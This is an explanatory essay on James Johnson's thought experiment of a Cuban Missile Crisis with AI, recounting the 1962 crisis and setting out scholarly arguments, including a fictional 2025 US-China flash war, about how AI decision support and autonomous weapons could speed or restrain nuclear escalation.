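# James Johnson's thought experiment of a Cuban Missile Crisis with AI

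## How the Cuban Missile Crisis was defused in October 1962

The thought experiment of a Cuban Missile Crisis with AI replays October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. In the replay, the decision-makers use AI for advice, and some of their weapons can act without them. The idea is usually associated with James Johnson, a strategic-studies scholar at the University of Aberdeen who wrote *AI and the bomb* (2023). He has argued in War on the Rocks that greater speed and shortened decision-making make nuclear crises more random.

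In *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age* (2022), Johnson mentions the 1962 crisis only in passing and works through future clashes between the United States and China. Other writers have put AI into the Cuban crisis itself. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* imagines an AI system deciding whether to launch, and Ruhl (2022), in *Sixty years after the Cuban Missile Crisis*, cites research by the political scientist Michael Horowitz on AI and the crisis. Using Johnson's approach to replay the crisis with AI therefore extends his argument to a case he did not work through in that article.

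A counterfactual is a reasoned account of what would have followed if one condition had been different. A decision-support system is software that analyses information and suggests actions, while a human decides. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human approving each attack. Inadvertent escalation, the subject of Johnson's *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021), occurs when one side escalates by crossing a line it thinks harmless but its adversary thinks important. Johnson also discusses a "minimal-rewrite rule", under which a good counterfactual changes as few established facts as possible. Applying this rule to 1962 requires an accurate account of the crisis, and historians have revised several of the facts since the 1960s.

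### Six days in secret

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet medium-range missiles in western Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy learned of them on the morning of 16 October. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) recounts that a few senior officials, worried about losing a plane, had stopped direct flights over the island for five weeks, just as the missiles were arriving. Without that pause, Kennedy might have learned of the missiles a month sooner, which would have left more time for diplomacy. If they had been discovered later, he might have faced many missiles ready to fire.

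Kennedy deliberated in secret until 22 October with a group of advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm). They debated a naval blockade, air strikes of various sizes, and a full bombing campaign followed by invasion. They quickly dismissed diplomacy on its own. *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (Glaeser, 2025) says this was partly because the Soviets had lied about the missiles and partly because talks would give Soviet crews time to finish the launch sites. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, wrote to Kennedy on 18 October that he should try diplomacy first, since other courses would still be open if it failed. Nobody on the ExComm pressed the idea, a failure that the historian Bernstein still finds hard to explain in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*.

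Kennedy at first favoured an air strike, but over the week he moved towards a blockade. A strike would kill Russians and leave no room for talks, and on 21 October the head of Tactical Air Command told him that a large attack would destroy only 90 to 95 per cent of the strategic missiles. A blockade would give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to reflect, and Kennedy could still order a strike later. Kennedy announced the blockade on television on 22 October and called it a "quarantine", because a blockade legally required a declaration of war.

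The quarantine could stop new shipments but not remove the missiles already on the island, and no one on the ExComm could show why it alone would make Khrushchev remove them. It was backed by the prospect of an invasion, which Glaeser describes as the default if Khrushchev held firm. On 24 October American forces went to DEFCON-2, the alert level one step short of general nuclear war. Kennedy told the military to be ready to attack on 29 or 30 October.

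Domestic politics made it hard for Kennedy to settle for less. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the missiles barely changed the military balance and told his colleagues, "This is a domestic political problem." Kennedy and his brother Robert, the attorney general, agreed in private that Congress would have moved to impeach a president who did nothing. Glaeser concludes from this pressure that Kennedy would more likely than not have ordered the invasion if Khrushchev had refused to back down.

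### The letters and the private offer

On the evening of Friday 26 October, a long, rambling telegram arrived from Khrushchev, offering to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On Saturday morning, Radio Moscow broadcast a second, more businesslike message, which demanded that the United States also withdraw its fifteen Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. Historians are now sure that Khrushchev wrote both messages, Morgan reports, though for years they supposed that other Soviet leaders had written the second. Just after sending the first, Khrushchev had read a translation of a newspaper column by Walter Lippmann that proposed swapping the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey.

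Most of the ExComm wanted to answer the first letter and ignore the second because they feared that a trade would damage American credibility in NATO. Kennedy kept returning to the trade because the Jupiters were obsolete and he saw that it would be hard to justify an invasion to the world while such an offer stood.

While they argued, they received bad news about two aircraft. A Soviet anti-aircraft missile had shot down a U-2 over eastern Cuba, killing its pilot, Major Rudolph Anderson. Khrushchev had forbidden his forces to fire on these planes. But the missile crew expected an invasion and feared that Anderson's photographs would guide it, so they called headquarters. The Soviet commander in Cuba was unavailable, and his deputy gave permission to fire. History News Network's *The Other Terrifying Lesson of the Cuban Missile Crisis* follows a somewhat different account by Daniel Ellsberg,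 who studied the crisis for the Pentagon in 1964. Moscow did not order the attack in either account, but in Ellsberg's the local missile commander gave the order, after Cuban gunners had begun firing at American planes on Fidel Castro's instructions.

Many of Kennedy's advisers assumed that the Kremlin had ordered the shootdown as a deliberate escalation, even though that made no sense alongside its offer to settle. Kennedy had earlier said he would respond to a shootdown by attacking the battery responsible, and his military advisers urged him to bomb at least that site. He decided against it because a strike would kill Soviet soldiers just as Khrushchev was proposing a deal.

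The other U-2 was collecting air samples near the North Pole to track Soviet nuclear tests when its pilot strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters carrying air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads took off to protect him. Soviet officers could easily have mistaken the flight for reconnaissance ahead of a bomber attack, but the pilots stayed calm and the U-2 got home. "There is always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word," Kennedy said. Glaeser thinks this misplaces the blame, since the flight was routine, had been scheduled beforehand, and became provocative only because circumstances had changed.

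That evening Kennedy sent Khrushchev a formal reply that offered the non-invasion pledge but left out the Jupiters. After adjourning the ExComm at 7.45, he told a handful of its members about a second, secret offer to withdraw the Jupiters in four or five months, provided that the Soviets never spoke of it. Robert Kennedy took this offer to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and asked for an answer within a day. According to Ellsberg's notes, he also warned that if an American plane was shot at again, the United States would attack all the anti-aircraft sites and probably the missiles, and an invasion would almost surely follow. Castro did not receive this warning, although his gunners were doing some of the shooting.

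Khrushchev also had reasons to act quickly. His officers had shot down a plane against his orders. Castro, convinced that the Americans were about to invade, had dictated a letter urging a full Soviet nuclear strike if they did. On Sunday 28 October, Khrushchev and the Presidium, the Soviet ruling body, accepted Kennedy's terms. Khrushchev later wrote to his ambassador in Havana that Castro's letter had influenced his decision.

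### Submarine B-59

Neither leader knew that another Soviet officer may have come close to starting a nuclear exchange that Saturday. Moscow had sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo among its twenty-two. American ships and aircraft hunted one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. Washington had described this signal to Moscow a few days earlier, but there is no evidence that the description reached the captains. B-59's batteries were nearly flat, its compartments were at about 50 degrees Celsius, and men were fainting.

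American records document well what happened outside the submarine B-59. The deck logs of the destroyers *Beale* and *Cony*, which the National Security Archive (2022) has published with other naval records, show the tracking, the signalling and the submarine's surfacing that evening. Events aboard are less well documented. The report that the Soviet commanders drafted for their superiors in December 1962 does not mention an incident on B-59, and the Archive infers that the commanders meant to keep it secret. The claim that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to use the nuclear torpedo comes from recollections that began to appear in 1995 and are inconsistent with one another.

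Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, gave the best-known account to the journalist Mozgovoi, who published it in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). According to Orlov, Savitsky shouted "We're going to blast them now!" while the submarine was still under water. He then calmed down, consulted the political officer and brigade chief of staff Vasily Arkhipov, and decided to surface.

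Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, told the Archive's Svetlana Savranskaya in 2012 that the danger came after Savitsky's submarine surfaced. In Ketov's account, Savitsky climbed into the conning tower, met searchlights and gunfire from aircraft, and believed that war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer with his equipment was blocking the narrow stairway, and Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

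Arkhipov's only known public account is a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997, titled in English *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He did not mention his own part in the affair, and the word "nuclear" appears only in a newspaper headline he denounced. Arkhipov said the submarine did not use its weapons because the searchlights blinded the captain, Savitsky, who "physically could not give any orders". By the time Savitsky could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the boat. Ketov described the emergency dive as an order actually given, but Arkhipov described it as something that could have happened. He added that if the captain had dived on instinct, nobody below would have asked whether the plane was shooting at them or around them.

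Each account is hard to trust completely. Arkhipov was on the tower, but he was defending the navy's reputation and was plainly angry at the press. Orlov did not witness what happened there, and Ketov was on a different submarine. When the story reached the wider public in 2002, Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, summed it up as "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. The evidence does not support so strong a claim. Morgan, who accepts the scene on the ladder, thinks B-59 was not quite as close to firing as earlier writers believed. Arkhipov, Orlov and Ketov all describe a captain who was out of touch with Moscow and had to judge for himself what the Americans were doing. They disagree about whether he was held back by his own second thoughts, by a colleague and a blocked stairway, or by a few seconds of blindness.

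### Why there was no war

Historians disagree about what kept the peace. How the crisis would unfold with AI depends on the answer, because new technology can only remove a cause of peace that actually existed.

For about 25 years, the standard explanation for the peaceful outcome was Kennedy's skill. His aides Theodore Sorensen and Arthur Schlesinger, and then Robert Kennedy in *Thirteen Days*, described a president who calmly weighed his options and forced Khrushchev to retreat without conceding anything in return. The New Republic's *The Book That Stopped an Outbreak of Nuclear War* also credits Kennedy's reading that year of *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how the First World War began. In all these accounts, Kennedy prevented war through deliberation and pressure that he could increase gradually.

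The ExComm recordings weaken this view. Bernstein finds the discussions unfocused, with no systematic attempt to work out why the Soviets had sent the missiles. The sociologist David Gibson, whose analysis Morgan summarises, argues that the group reached agreement partly by ceasing to talk about certain risks, such as having to bomb operational missiles if the blockade failed. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, disagrees with some political scientists who still hold up the meetings as a model of rational debate. He objects that ten days of talk never brought hawks and doves together, and that Kennedy worked behind his own advisers' backs. The older account is still right in one respect, because the discussion, however poor, lasted long enough for Kennedy to move from wanting an air strike at the start of the week to wanting a blockade by the end.

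Bernstein argues that the secret bargain was central to the settlement. Only about half of Kennedy's top advisers knew about the offer to remove the Jupiter missiles, and it stayed secret for about twenty-five years. If Bernstein is right, a concession helped to end the crisis, and a private channel made that concession possible. How much the Jupiters mattered is less certain, since Khrushchev's first letter had not asked for their removal. Kennedy hoped that removing them would let Khrushchev present the settlement as a win, but the secrecy Kennedy insisted on prevented Khrushchev from doing so in public.

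James Blight, a psychologist whose work Katzenstein draws on heavily, looks for an explanation in what the leaders felt. He argues that during the worst hours they stopped calculating the odds of nuclear war and became afraid that it could happen at all. This gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a common aim, to prevent a war that neither wanted but that might start anyway. The economist Thomas Schelling, the leading theorist of nuclear bargaining, did not share this fear. He reasoned that no sensible leader would choose nuclear war, expected Khrushchev's humiliation with some exuberance, and could not understand the anxiety in the White House. Fear is difficult to document, and Blight has to reconstruct it from tapes, papers and interviews, but some participants certainly remembered it. The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 55* describes Castro and McNamara in 1992 holding thumb and forefinger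 almost together to show how close war had come, their voices cracking. Kennedy's restraint over Anderson's plane and Khrushchev's quick acceptance on the Sunday both fit Blight's account, although a calm calculation of the consequences could also have produced them.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who searched the American military archives, doubts that the leaders' decisions were always the ones that counted. He tested two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. High reliability theory holds that good design and discipline can keep it under control, while normal accident theory holds that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. Sagan found evidence for both but favoured normal accident theory. On 25 October a sentry at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it, and the wrong alarm rang at an airfield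 in Wisconsin, the one that meant nuclear war. Pilots were already heading down the runway when an officer drove out to stop them. On 28 October radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to explode near Tampa, because someone had loaded a test tape simulating such a launch just as a satellite came over the horizon.

Glaeser explains why such incidents multiply in a crisis. Once troops leave barracks for the field, they heed the officers beside them more than distant superiors and begin to interpret orders in light of local dangers. Each leader believed that the other still had full control, and so read every local action as policy. Yet people on the spot also stopped several of these incidents, as the officer on the runway did. The luck that people credit therefore often included someone's judgement, as well as the chance that this person was there. Glaeser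 thinks superior American force, rather than luck, made Khrushchev yield, though luck left him the opportunity to do so.

An invasion would probably have used up that chance. The Soviets had about 43,000 men in Cuba, while the Americans estimated about 10,000. They had also brought 104 warheads for short-range weapons and bombers, in addition to those for the strategic missiles. McNamara first learned about these tactical warheads at a conference in Havana in 1992, where he said that an invasion would have led to nuclear war with 99 per cent probability. Katzenstein rightly distrusts such a precise figure. On 26 October 1962, though, the CIA director, John McCone, had shown Kennedy a photograph of a Luna, a short-range Soviet missile, in Cuba and pointed out that it could carry a nuclear warhead, but nobody followed this up.

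## Johnson's argument that AI makes nuclear crises more dangerous

Johnson's *AI and the bomb* opens with a fictional war between the United States and China. None of its chapter titles mentions the Cuban crisis, and the chapter-by-chapter review on the website Stratheia describes no replay of it. In his article on counterfactuals, Johnson counts the crisis among the Cold War's close calls and among the events that deterrence theory failed to predict. He adds that scholars took several decades to discover how much misperception had mattered in it. In a footnote to his 2021 article on inadvertent escalation, he cites the crisis as a case in which poor information about military operations contributed to escalation.

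The 2021 article is a good guide to the book. The book's third chapter has nearly the same title as the article, and Arms Control Today's review, *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), quotes a passage from the book that appears almost word for word in the article.

### Three old causes of escalation

Johnson starts from *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) by the political scientist Barry Posen, who traced inadvertent escalation to the security dilemma, the fog of war and offensive military doctrine. Johnson argues that AI worsens all three, mostly by improving conventional weapons and changing the information leaders receive. Few of the mechanisms he describes require AI to control nuclear weapons.

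A security dilemma arises when a state arms to protect itself and so makes its rival feel less safe. AI could improve the sensors, guidance and drones that track submarines and mobile missile launchers. A state may want these only for a conventional war, while its rival sees them as a threat to its ability to retaliate. If the rival then goes on alert or makes threats, the first state may see this as unprovoked aggression, because it didn't consider its own weapons provocative. Dependence on computer networks adds to the danger, because a military that cannot fight without its networks gives an enemy a reason to attack them early and has a reason to strike before it loses them.

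According to Arms Control Today's review, Johnson's book describes a more volatile "AI security dilemma". Breakthroughs may come so fast that states rush to be first. Rivals may also fear civilian technology, such as communication satellites, and the private firms that develop it outside government control. Kennedy's problem was simpler in this respect because a U-2 could photograph a missile site.

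The fog of war is the confusion that surrounds any military operation. It makes campaigns harder to control, makes defensive moves look offensive, and increases the fear of surprise attack. Johnson thinks that even with better data analysis, leaders would face so much information, much of it unreliable, that they would fall back on mental shortcuts and existing beliefs.

Disinformation would make this worse. A state or third party could use AI tools to spread false reports of a nuclear detonation or of missiles leaving their bases. Johnson cites the mistaken phone alert that warned Hawaii of a missile attack in 2018, and the doctored images that spread in India after a terrorist attack in Kashmir in 2019, when public anger helped bring India and Pakistan close to conflict. He does not attribute either episode to AI, and he acknowledges that nobody knows how such techniques would work in a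 nuclear crisis. The Indian case supports his narrower point that false reports can add to public pressure on leaders to retaliate. Kennedy avoided most of that pressure during his six days of secret deliberation.

Posen's third cause, offensive doctrine, concerns plans to hit an enemy's radars, air defences and command posts early in a war. Several countries use the same networks for conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant to win a conventional battle can look like the start of an attempt to disarm them. A government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them first. AI could make commanders more confident that they can find hidden forces. Johnson argues that the adversary's belief in this ability matters more than the ability itself. He reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, and he compares their worries to Soviet concerns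 about a missile gap.

### Less time and more deference

All three causes become more dangerous when leaders have less time between learning of an event and having to act on it. Leaders in a crisis are already tired and frightened, and their information is ambiguous. Johnson (2023) argues in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* that if events also move at machine speed, leaders will probably miss subtle signals even when they receive good evidence of the adversary's intentions. The hardest message to send in a hurry is one that combines firmness with restraint, as Robert Kennedy's did on 27 October 1962, when he gave the Soviet ambassador a warning and a secret concession in the same conversation.

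Leaders short of time may also rely on software, which can expose them to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Johnson suggests that people may assume the output rests on hard science, believe the machine handles problems too fast and complex for them, or fear that it will outsmart or overrule them. *Dr. Strangelove Redux?* (Johnson, 2020) examined decision-support systems that take over work that once relied on human empathy, creativity and intuition. In a crisis, empathy helps a leader see why an adversary feels threatened.

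At a seminar described in NTI's *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence*, Johnson asked whether commanders would become too reliant on AI or would distrust its recommendations. He also wondered how an adversary would calculate risks if it knew that machines were involved on the other side.

Some of the errors that worry Johnson occur without AI. He notes that leaders overrate their control of events and imagine their adversaries as more disciplined and centralised than they are. Kennedy's advisers made the second mistake when they assumed that Moscow had ordered the attack on Major Anderson's plane. Johnson argues that AI would compound such errors, but he admits that his case is "mostly deductive" because there is so little evidence about nuclear escalation.

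### The flash war of 2025

In a flash war, interacting automated systems escalate the conflict faster than leaders can follow. Johnson (2022) described such a war over Taiwan in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, and the book opens with the same story. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, had already begun an article with an imagined US-Chinese flash war in May 2024. It ends in a limited nuclear exchange whose cause nobody fully understands.

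In Johnson's version, China has been holding military drills around Taiwan, and both China and the United States rush new decision-support systems into service. The United States deploys its Strategic Prediction & Recommendation System (SPRS) before testing is complete, to help with non-lethal work such as logistics, cyber operations and energy management. China responds with a similar system, the Strategic & Intelligence Advisory System (SIAS). The timeline starts on 14 June 2025, the day after Taiwan's president received an American delegation, although Johnson's opening lines date the nuclear exchange to 12 December.

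| Time | Event | Machine or human |
|---|---|---|
| 06:30 | A Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel on a spying mission and sinks it | Accident |
| 06:50 | Bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations inflame the crisis beyond Beijing's ability to contain it | AI-enabled tools; the story does not identify their users |
| 07:15 | Cyber intrusions against American and Taiwanese forces increase, Chinese space weapons manoeuvre, Chinese logistics systems activate and nuclear missile launchers move | Partly automated; the story mentions no human order |
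| 07:20 | SPRS reports a major threat and recommends a show of force | Machine advice |
| 07:25 | The White House sends an autonomous bomber over the Taiwan Strait | Human authorisation |
| 07:35 | SIAS reports heavier communications between American commanders in the Pacific and the Pentagon | Machine warning |
| 07:40 | SIAS raises its estimate of the threat of an American first strike | Machine assessment |
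| 07:45 | SIAS recommends a limited conventional strike on American forces, including the base on Guam | Machine advice |
| 07:50 | Chinese military leaders approve the strike, which SIAS has already planned | Human authorisation |
| 07:55 | SPRS warns of the attack and recommends an immediate limited nuclear strike | Machine advice |

In Johnson's story, people approve the bomber flight, the Chinese attack and the nuclear exchange, which kills millions. They approve the first two within five minutes of receiving the advice. Johnson gives no time for the American decision to use nuclear weapons, but he writes that political leaders in both capitals authorised the exchange. A rule that a human must authorise every attack would therefore not have prevented this war. Arms Control Today's reviewer draws a similar lesson, that AI need not control nuclear weapons to help start a nuclear war. Stratheia's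 reviewer describes the two sides as trusting AI to make "fully autonomous decisions", but this does not fit the story as Johnson published it in 2022, in which he stresses that neither side used fully autonomous weapons.

Each system also responds to actions that the other has prompted. After SPRS recommends a show of force, SIAS detects a surge in American communications and classifies it as a sign of an attack. China then strikes, and SPRS has a real attack to report. Afterwards the designers cannot explain how the software reached its conclusions, and nobody has kept the records needed to reconstruct its reasoning.

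The whole sequence takes 85 minutes, about a hundredth of the six days Kennedy spent deliberating in secret. Even on the last weekend of the crisis, when Kennedy was most pressed, his brother asked the Soviets for an answer within a day, which is about seventeen times the length of Johnson's war. The comparison is somewhat favorable to 1962, because Khrushchev did not know at first that American intelligence had found the missiles, and Kennedy could choose when to make the crisis public, a head start that neither side would have after a collision at sea.

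Johnson also chose the time pressure in his story. At 07:20 no missile is in the air, and nothing forces the White House to answer SPRS within five minutes. The Chinese leaders have a better reason to hurry, since they fear that an American strike is about to disarm them. The story shows how a war could start if leaders deferred to software this quickly, but it would take experiments and wargames to study whether they would.

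### Where Johnson thinks AI could help

Johnson expects AI to reinforce the effects of other advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and cyber weapons. He writes, "In isolation, AI is unlikely to be a strategic game changer." According to Stratheia's review of the book, Johnson blames technological change in general for faster wars and less time for decisions, and treats AI as one product of that change. A replay of 1962 that added AI but kept the bombers and missiles of the time would therefore leave out much of what he fears.

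He also expects AI to make little difference to nuclear command and control, which has used automation for decades. Nuclear-armed states broadly agree that machines should not make launch decisions. Johnson calls this consensus fragile, because competition among several nuclear powers may tempt one of them to break it.

Some uses of AI could make war less likely. Johnson suggests that better early-warning systems might catch false alarms, especially in countries such as China that lack the satellites and radars of the United States and Russia. Software could find weaknesses in command networks before an enemy does. Johnson also says that long-endurance drones could make nuclear forces harder to destroy, giving their owners less reason to fear a disarming strike.

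Johnson's most important concession is that AI could give commanders more time, which seems to contradict his central claim. He replies that the same tools also speed up the war. A commander who understands a situation ten minutes sooner gains nothing if the enemy also acts ten minutes sooner. This is a reasonable answer, but the outcome then depends on which effect is larger, and Johnson measures neither. Commanders would probably gain the most time where the adversary's forces move slowly, as Soviet ships did on their way to Cuba.

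Arms Control Today's reviewer calls the book the most important on preventing nuclear war in recent years, and praises Johnson's command of deterrence theory and his imagination. These are strengths one would expect of a deductive argument. The review contains no new evidence about how leaders behave when software advises them, so the book's reception does not settle the matter.

### Generative AI and "synthetic foresight"

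The systems in the flash war assess threats and recommend responses. Generative AI can also produce detailed simulations of what an adversary intends and how a crisis might unfold. In his earlier work, Johnson worried mostly that leaders would have too little time and too much unreliable information. In *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026), he adds the danger that they will have too many convincing simulations of the future.

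Johnson distinguishes forecasting, which estimates how likely an event is, from foresight, which imagines possible events so that planners are less easily surprised. A generative system can invent a scenario, illustrate it vividly and attach a probability to it. Leaders may then mistake the imagined scenario for a prediction. Johnson calls the result "synthetic foresight" and describes three ways it could make a crisis worse.

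Extreme scenarios may come to seem normal. If a system repeatedly simulates a Chinese nuclear response to American naval movements, planners may start to prepare for one, however unlikely it is. Johnson thinks language models tend to produce such scenarios because scholars have written far more about escalation than about crises that ended peacefully. The Cuban crisis is an obvious exception, since it ended without war but left unusually extensive records.

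Leaders may also misread an adversary's intentions with false certainty. When Iran retaliated against an American base in Qatar in 2025, it took care to avoid casualties, and human analysts recognised the restraint. Johnson conjectures that a generative system might have classified the attack simply as aggression, but he describes no system that made this error.

Finally, forecasts may become self-fulfilling, because each side's system treats the other side's precautions as confirmation of its own forecast. Johnson illustrates this with a fictional crisis over Taiwan in 2028, in which an American system called Starfire estimates an 82 per cent chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. An intelligence officer suggests that the Chinese may only be holding a drill, but the admiral in charge fears another Pearl Harbor. American forces raise their alert level and disperse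 their aircraft. In response, a Chinese system estimates a 91 per cent chance that the Americans will strike within 48 hours, so China mobilises its missile brigades, and Starfire's estimate rises to 95 per cent.

Johnson wrote the 2028 scenario with help from language models, including ChatGPT, partly to see how they portray a crisis. This is a sensible way to reveal the models' tendencies, but the scenario is weak evidence of how admirals would behave, particularly as Johnson thinks the models are biased towards escalation.

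The new argument still widens the old one because, if Johnson is right, AI could do harm even in a crisis as slow as that of 1962. The leaders in the flash war have minutes to decide, whereas Starfire's first warning covers four days. The Americans could use that time to consider other explanations or call Beijing, but they stop doing so because the forecast looks so precise.

Other scholars expect the opposite. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarises researchers' argument that in a crisis like the Cuban one, AI could offer an unemotional perspective and help untangle an adversary's motives, provided that humans keep control. Holmes and Wheeler make a similar case, and Johnson replies that when leaders are very uncertain, vivid simulations are likely to narrow the options they consider. He allows, though, that well-designed institutions could make AI a force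 for restraint. He mentions reports that analytic tools helped clarify activity at Pakistani bases during a recent crisis with India, which reduced the risk that routine movements would look like nuclear preparations.

A leader's character may also matter. In *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, Johnson (2026) borrows the psychologist Philip Tetlock's distinction between "foxes", who think flexibly and in probabilities, and "hedgehogs", who hold to one doctrine. He argues that the two would trust, question or override the same machine advice in different ways. In his article on synthetic foresight, he recommends deliberate pauses for officials of either kind, modelled on the time-outs doctors take to check a diagnosis and the checklists pilots complete before take-off.

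## Replaying the decisions of 1962 with AI

Kennedy's six days of secret deliberation were close to the deliberate pause that Johnson recommends. AI could have shortened or lengthened them, and it could later have affected the encounter with the submarine B-59, the response to the loss of Major Anderson's U-2, and the reading of Khrushchev's two letters. Johnson does not replay these decisions in any of the articles described above. Other authors have replayed parts of the crisis. For the other parts, a replay can only extend arguments they made about other cases.

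### Air strike or quarantine

Having time to deliberate seems to have restrained Kennedy, who favoured an air strike at the start of the week and a blockade by the end. Robert Kennedy wrote in *Thirteen Days* that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. He was defending his brother's record, but the president's early preference for a strike supports his claim.

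*The Ultimate What-If of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a historian's article in History News Network, tests the same idea by supposing that the U-2 found the missiles seven days later. This could easily have happened, since cloud had already delayed several flights. The missiles would have been closer to readiness, tempers would have had less time to cool, and Kennedy might have followed the Joint Chiefs into bombing and invasion. In this scenario, a Soviet tactical weapon then destroys the invasion fleet, the Americans drop fourteen nuclear bombs on Cuba, a Soviet bomber crew attacks New Orleans, and Khrushchev strikes first because his forces are too weak to wait. The first step is the most convincing, because each later one depends on another guess.

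It is not obvious that AI would have shortened the week Kennedy had to decide. His deadline came from the progress of the missile sites and the need to keep the discovery secret. American software that planned air strikes faster would have changed neither, but Soviet software might have exposed the secret. In Johnson's flash war, the Chinese system treats heavier American military communications as a warning. If a similar Soviet system had noticed American preparations before 22 October, Khrushchev could have guessed that the Americans had found the missiles, and Kennedy would have lost his head start. In this extension of Johnson's story, AI raises the risk if Khrushchev believes the warning.

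AI might also have given Kennedy more time. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that software that recognised a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to think, though he finds too little evidence to say whether AI would make nuclear crises safer overall. In Cuba, the longest delay came from the five-week pause in direct flights over the island. Kennedy learned of the missiles two days after the U-2 photographed them, so faster analysis could have saved two days at most. To shorten the pause, AI would have had to infer the missiles from other evidence, convincingly enough to make officials resume the flights. An uncrewed aircraft might also have shortened it, because losing one would have been more acceptable. Either change would have lowered the risk by leading to an earlier discovery, for the same reason that a later one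 would have raised it.

Better targeting could have made an attack more likely by giving commanders the greater confidence that worries Johnson. A system that seemed able to find every missile would have removed one objection to a strike, the air force's estimate that even a large attack would miss some of them. But better intelligence might also have revealed the true size of the Soviet force and its tactical warheads, making an invasion look much worse.

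In the Brookings commentary, Michael O'Hanlon thinks that an AI system trained on the doctrine of the day might have favoured attack. American officials regarded the Western Hemisphere as closed to hostile powers, and they could not confirm with any sensor that the Soviet warheads were absent. By that doctrine, the "cautious" course was to destroy the missiles before they were ready. O'Hanlon attributes Kennedy's resistance to attacking to his experience of combat in the Second World War and of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion. He concludes that a ban on AI starting a nuclear war should also cover conventional attacks on nuclear-capable weapons. He concedes that very good AI might have advised restraint, perhaps more reliably than some people would.

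O'Hanlon's contrast between a prudent president and a doctrinaire machine fits the end of the week better than the beginning. On 16 October, Kennedy leaned towards an air strike despite his war experience and his memory of the Bay of Pigs. O'Hanlon also imagines a machine with the power to decide, whereas a decision-support system would have added one more recommendation to a debate in which several advisers already favoured bombing. To change the outcome, it would have had to end that debate early. Automation bias could have had that effect, but the record of 1962 gives no way to estimate how likely that was.

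Berkoff (1997), an American army major, was more optimistic about AI in a much earlier master's thesis, *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy Decision-Making*. He studied the leader, the advisers and the organisations beneath them in the Cuban crisis and the Yom Kippur War of 1973, and then asked how an AI model would have influenced particular decisions. For Cuba, these included Kennedy's decision on the missiles in Turkey, the ExComm's timetable and neglected contingency plans, and the navy's use of anti-submarine forces. Berkoff concluded that AI would improve decision-making and remove some of the obstacles to it.

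His assumptions favour that conclusion. He imagines an AI that reasons and learns for itself, and one of his stated aims was to persuade governments and companies to pay for its development. Because his replay assumes a capable adviser, it reveals little about what would happen with an adviser that makes mistakes. Berkoff also values speed because it allows a state to act again before its rival has responded. The quarantine was useful for nearly the opposite reason, since it gave Khrushchev time to reflect.

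### The encounter with B-59

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys asks what would have happened if "a computer chip" had decided whether B-59 should fire. In his account, Arkhipov refused consent because he did not believe the Americans were attacking, and under Soviet rules his refusal prevented the launch. Ruhl also describes a veto, but the recollections of Orlov, Ketov and Arkhipov himself do not clearly describe one. A replay therefore has to allow for other things that may have stopped the captain from firing.

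If Ketov is right, Savitsky had already called for the torpedo, and a blocked stairway gave Arkhipov time to call him back. An autonomous weapon would have had no such delay and no colleague to intervene. If Arkhipov is right, the searchlights blinded Savitsky until it was clear that the plane was firing past the boat. A machine with good sensors might have recognised this at once, or it might equally have classified the gunfire as an attack and responded before anyone could correct it. A weapon programmed simply to return fire would have done so regardless of where the plane was aiming.

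In the abstract of GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, Horowitz singles out two features of autonomous weapons that could affect the stability of a crisis. They may act faster, and they may leave people with less control. Both would have mattered together on B-59, since speed could have removed the few seconds' delay that witnesses remember, and reduced human control could have prevented one man's intervention.

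Leys writes that in a crisis, autonomous weapons could react to false alarms, an adversary could trick them, rival systems could interact disastrously, and commanders could lose control of them. Moscow already had a version of the last problem with B-59, whose crew had been out of contact for two days. Leys also cites Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre expects even reluctant states to deploy such weapons in a crisis to keep their own soldiers out of danger. He warns that a robot with orders to shoot only in self-defence could still shoot when its owners would not want it to.

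Leys still argues that, with the right rules, autonomous weapons could make unintended escalation less likely. He begins from the *Caroline* standard, a nineteenth-century test that permits force against an expected attack only when the need is "instant, overwhelming" and leaves no time for deliberation. He also considers whether swarms of autonomous weapons could absorb a first strike. That idea suggests that a B-59 without a crew could have been safer than the one in his opening example, because Moscow could have ordered it never to fire first and accepted its loss without losing lives aboard.

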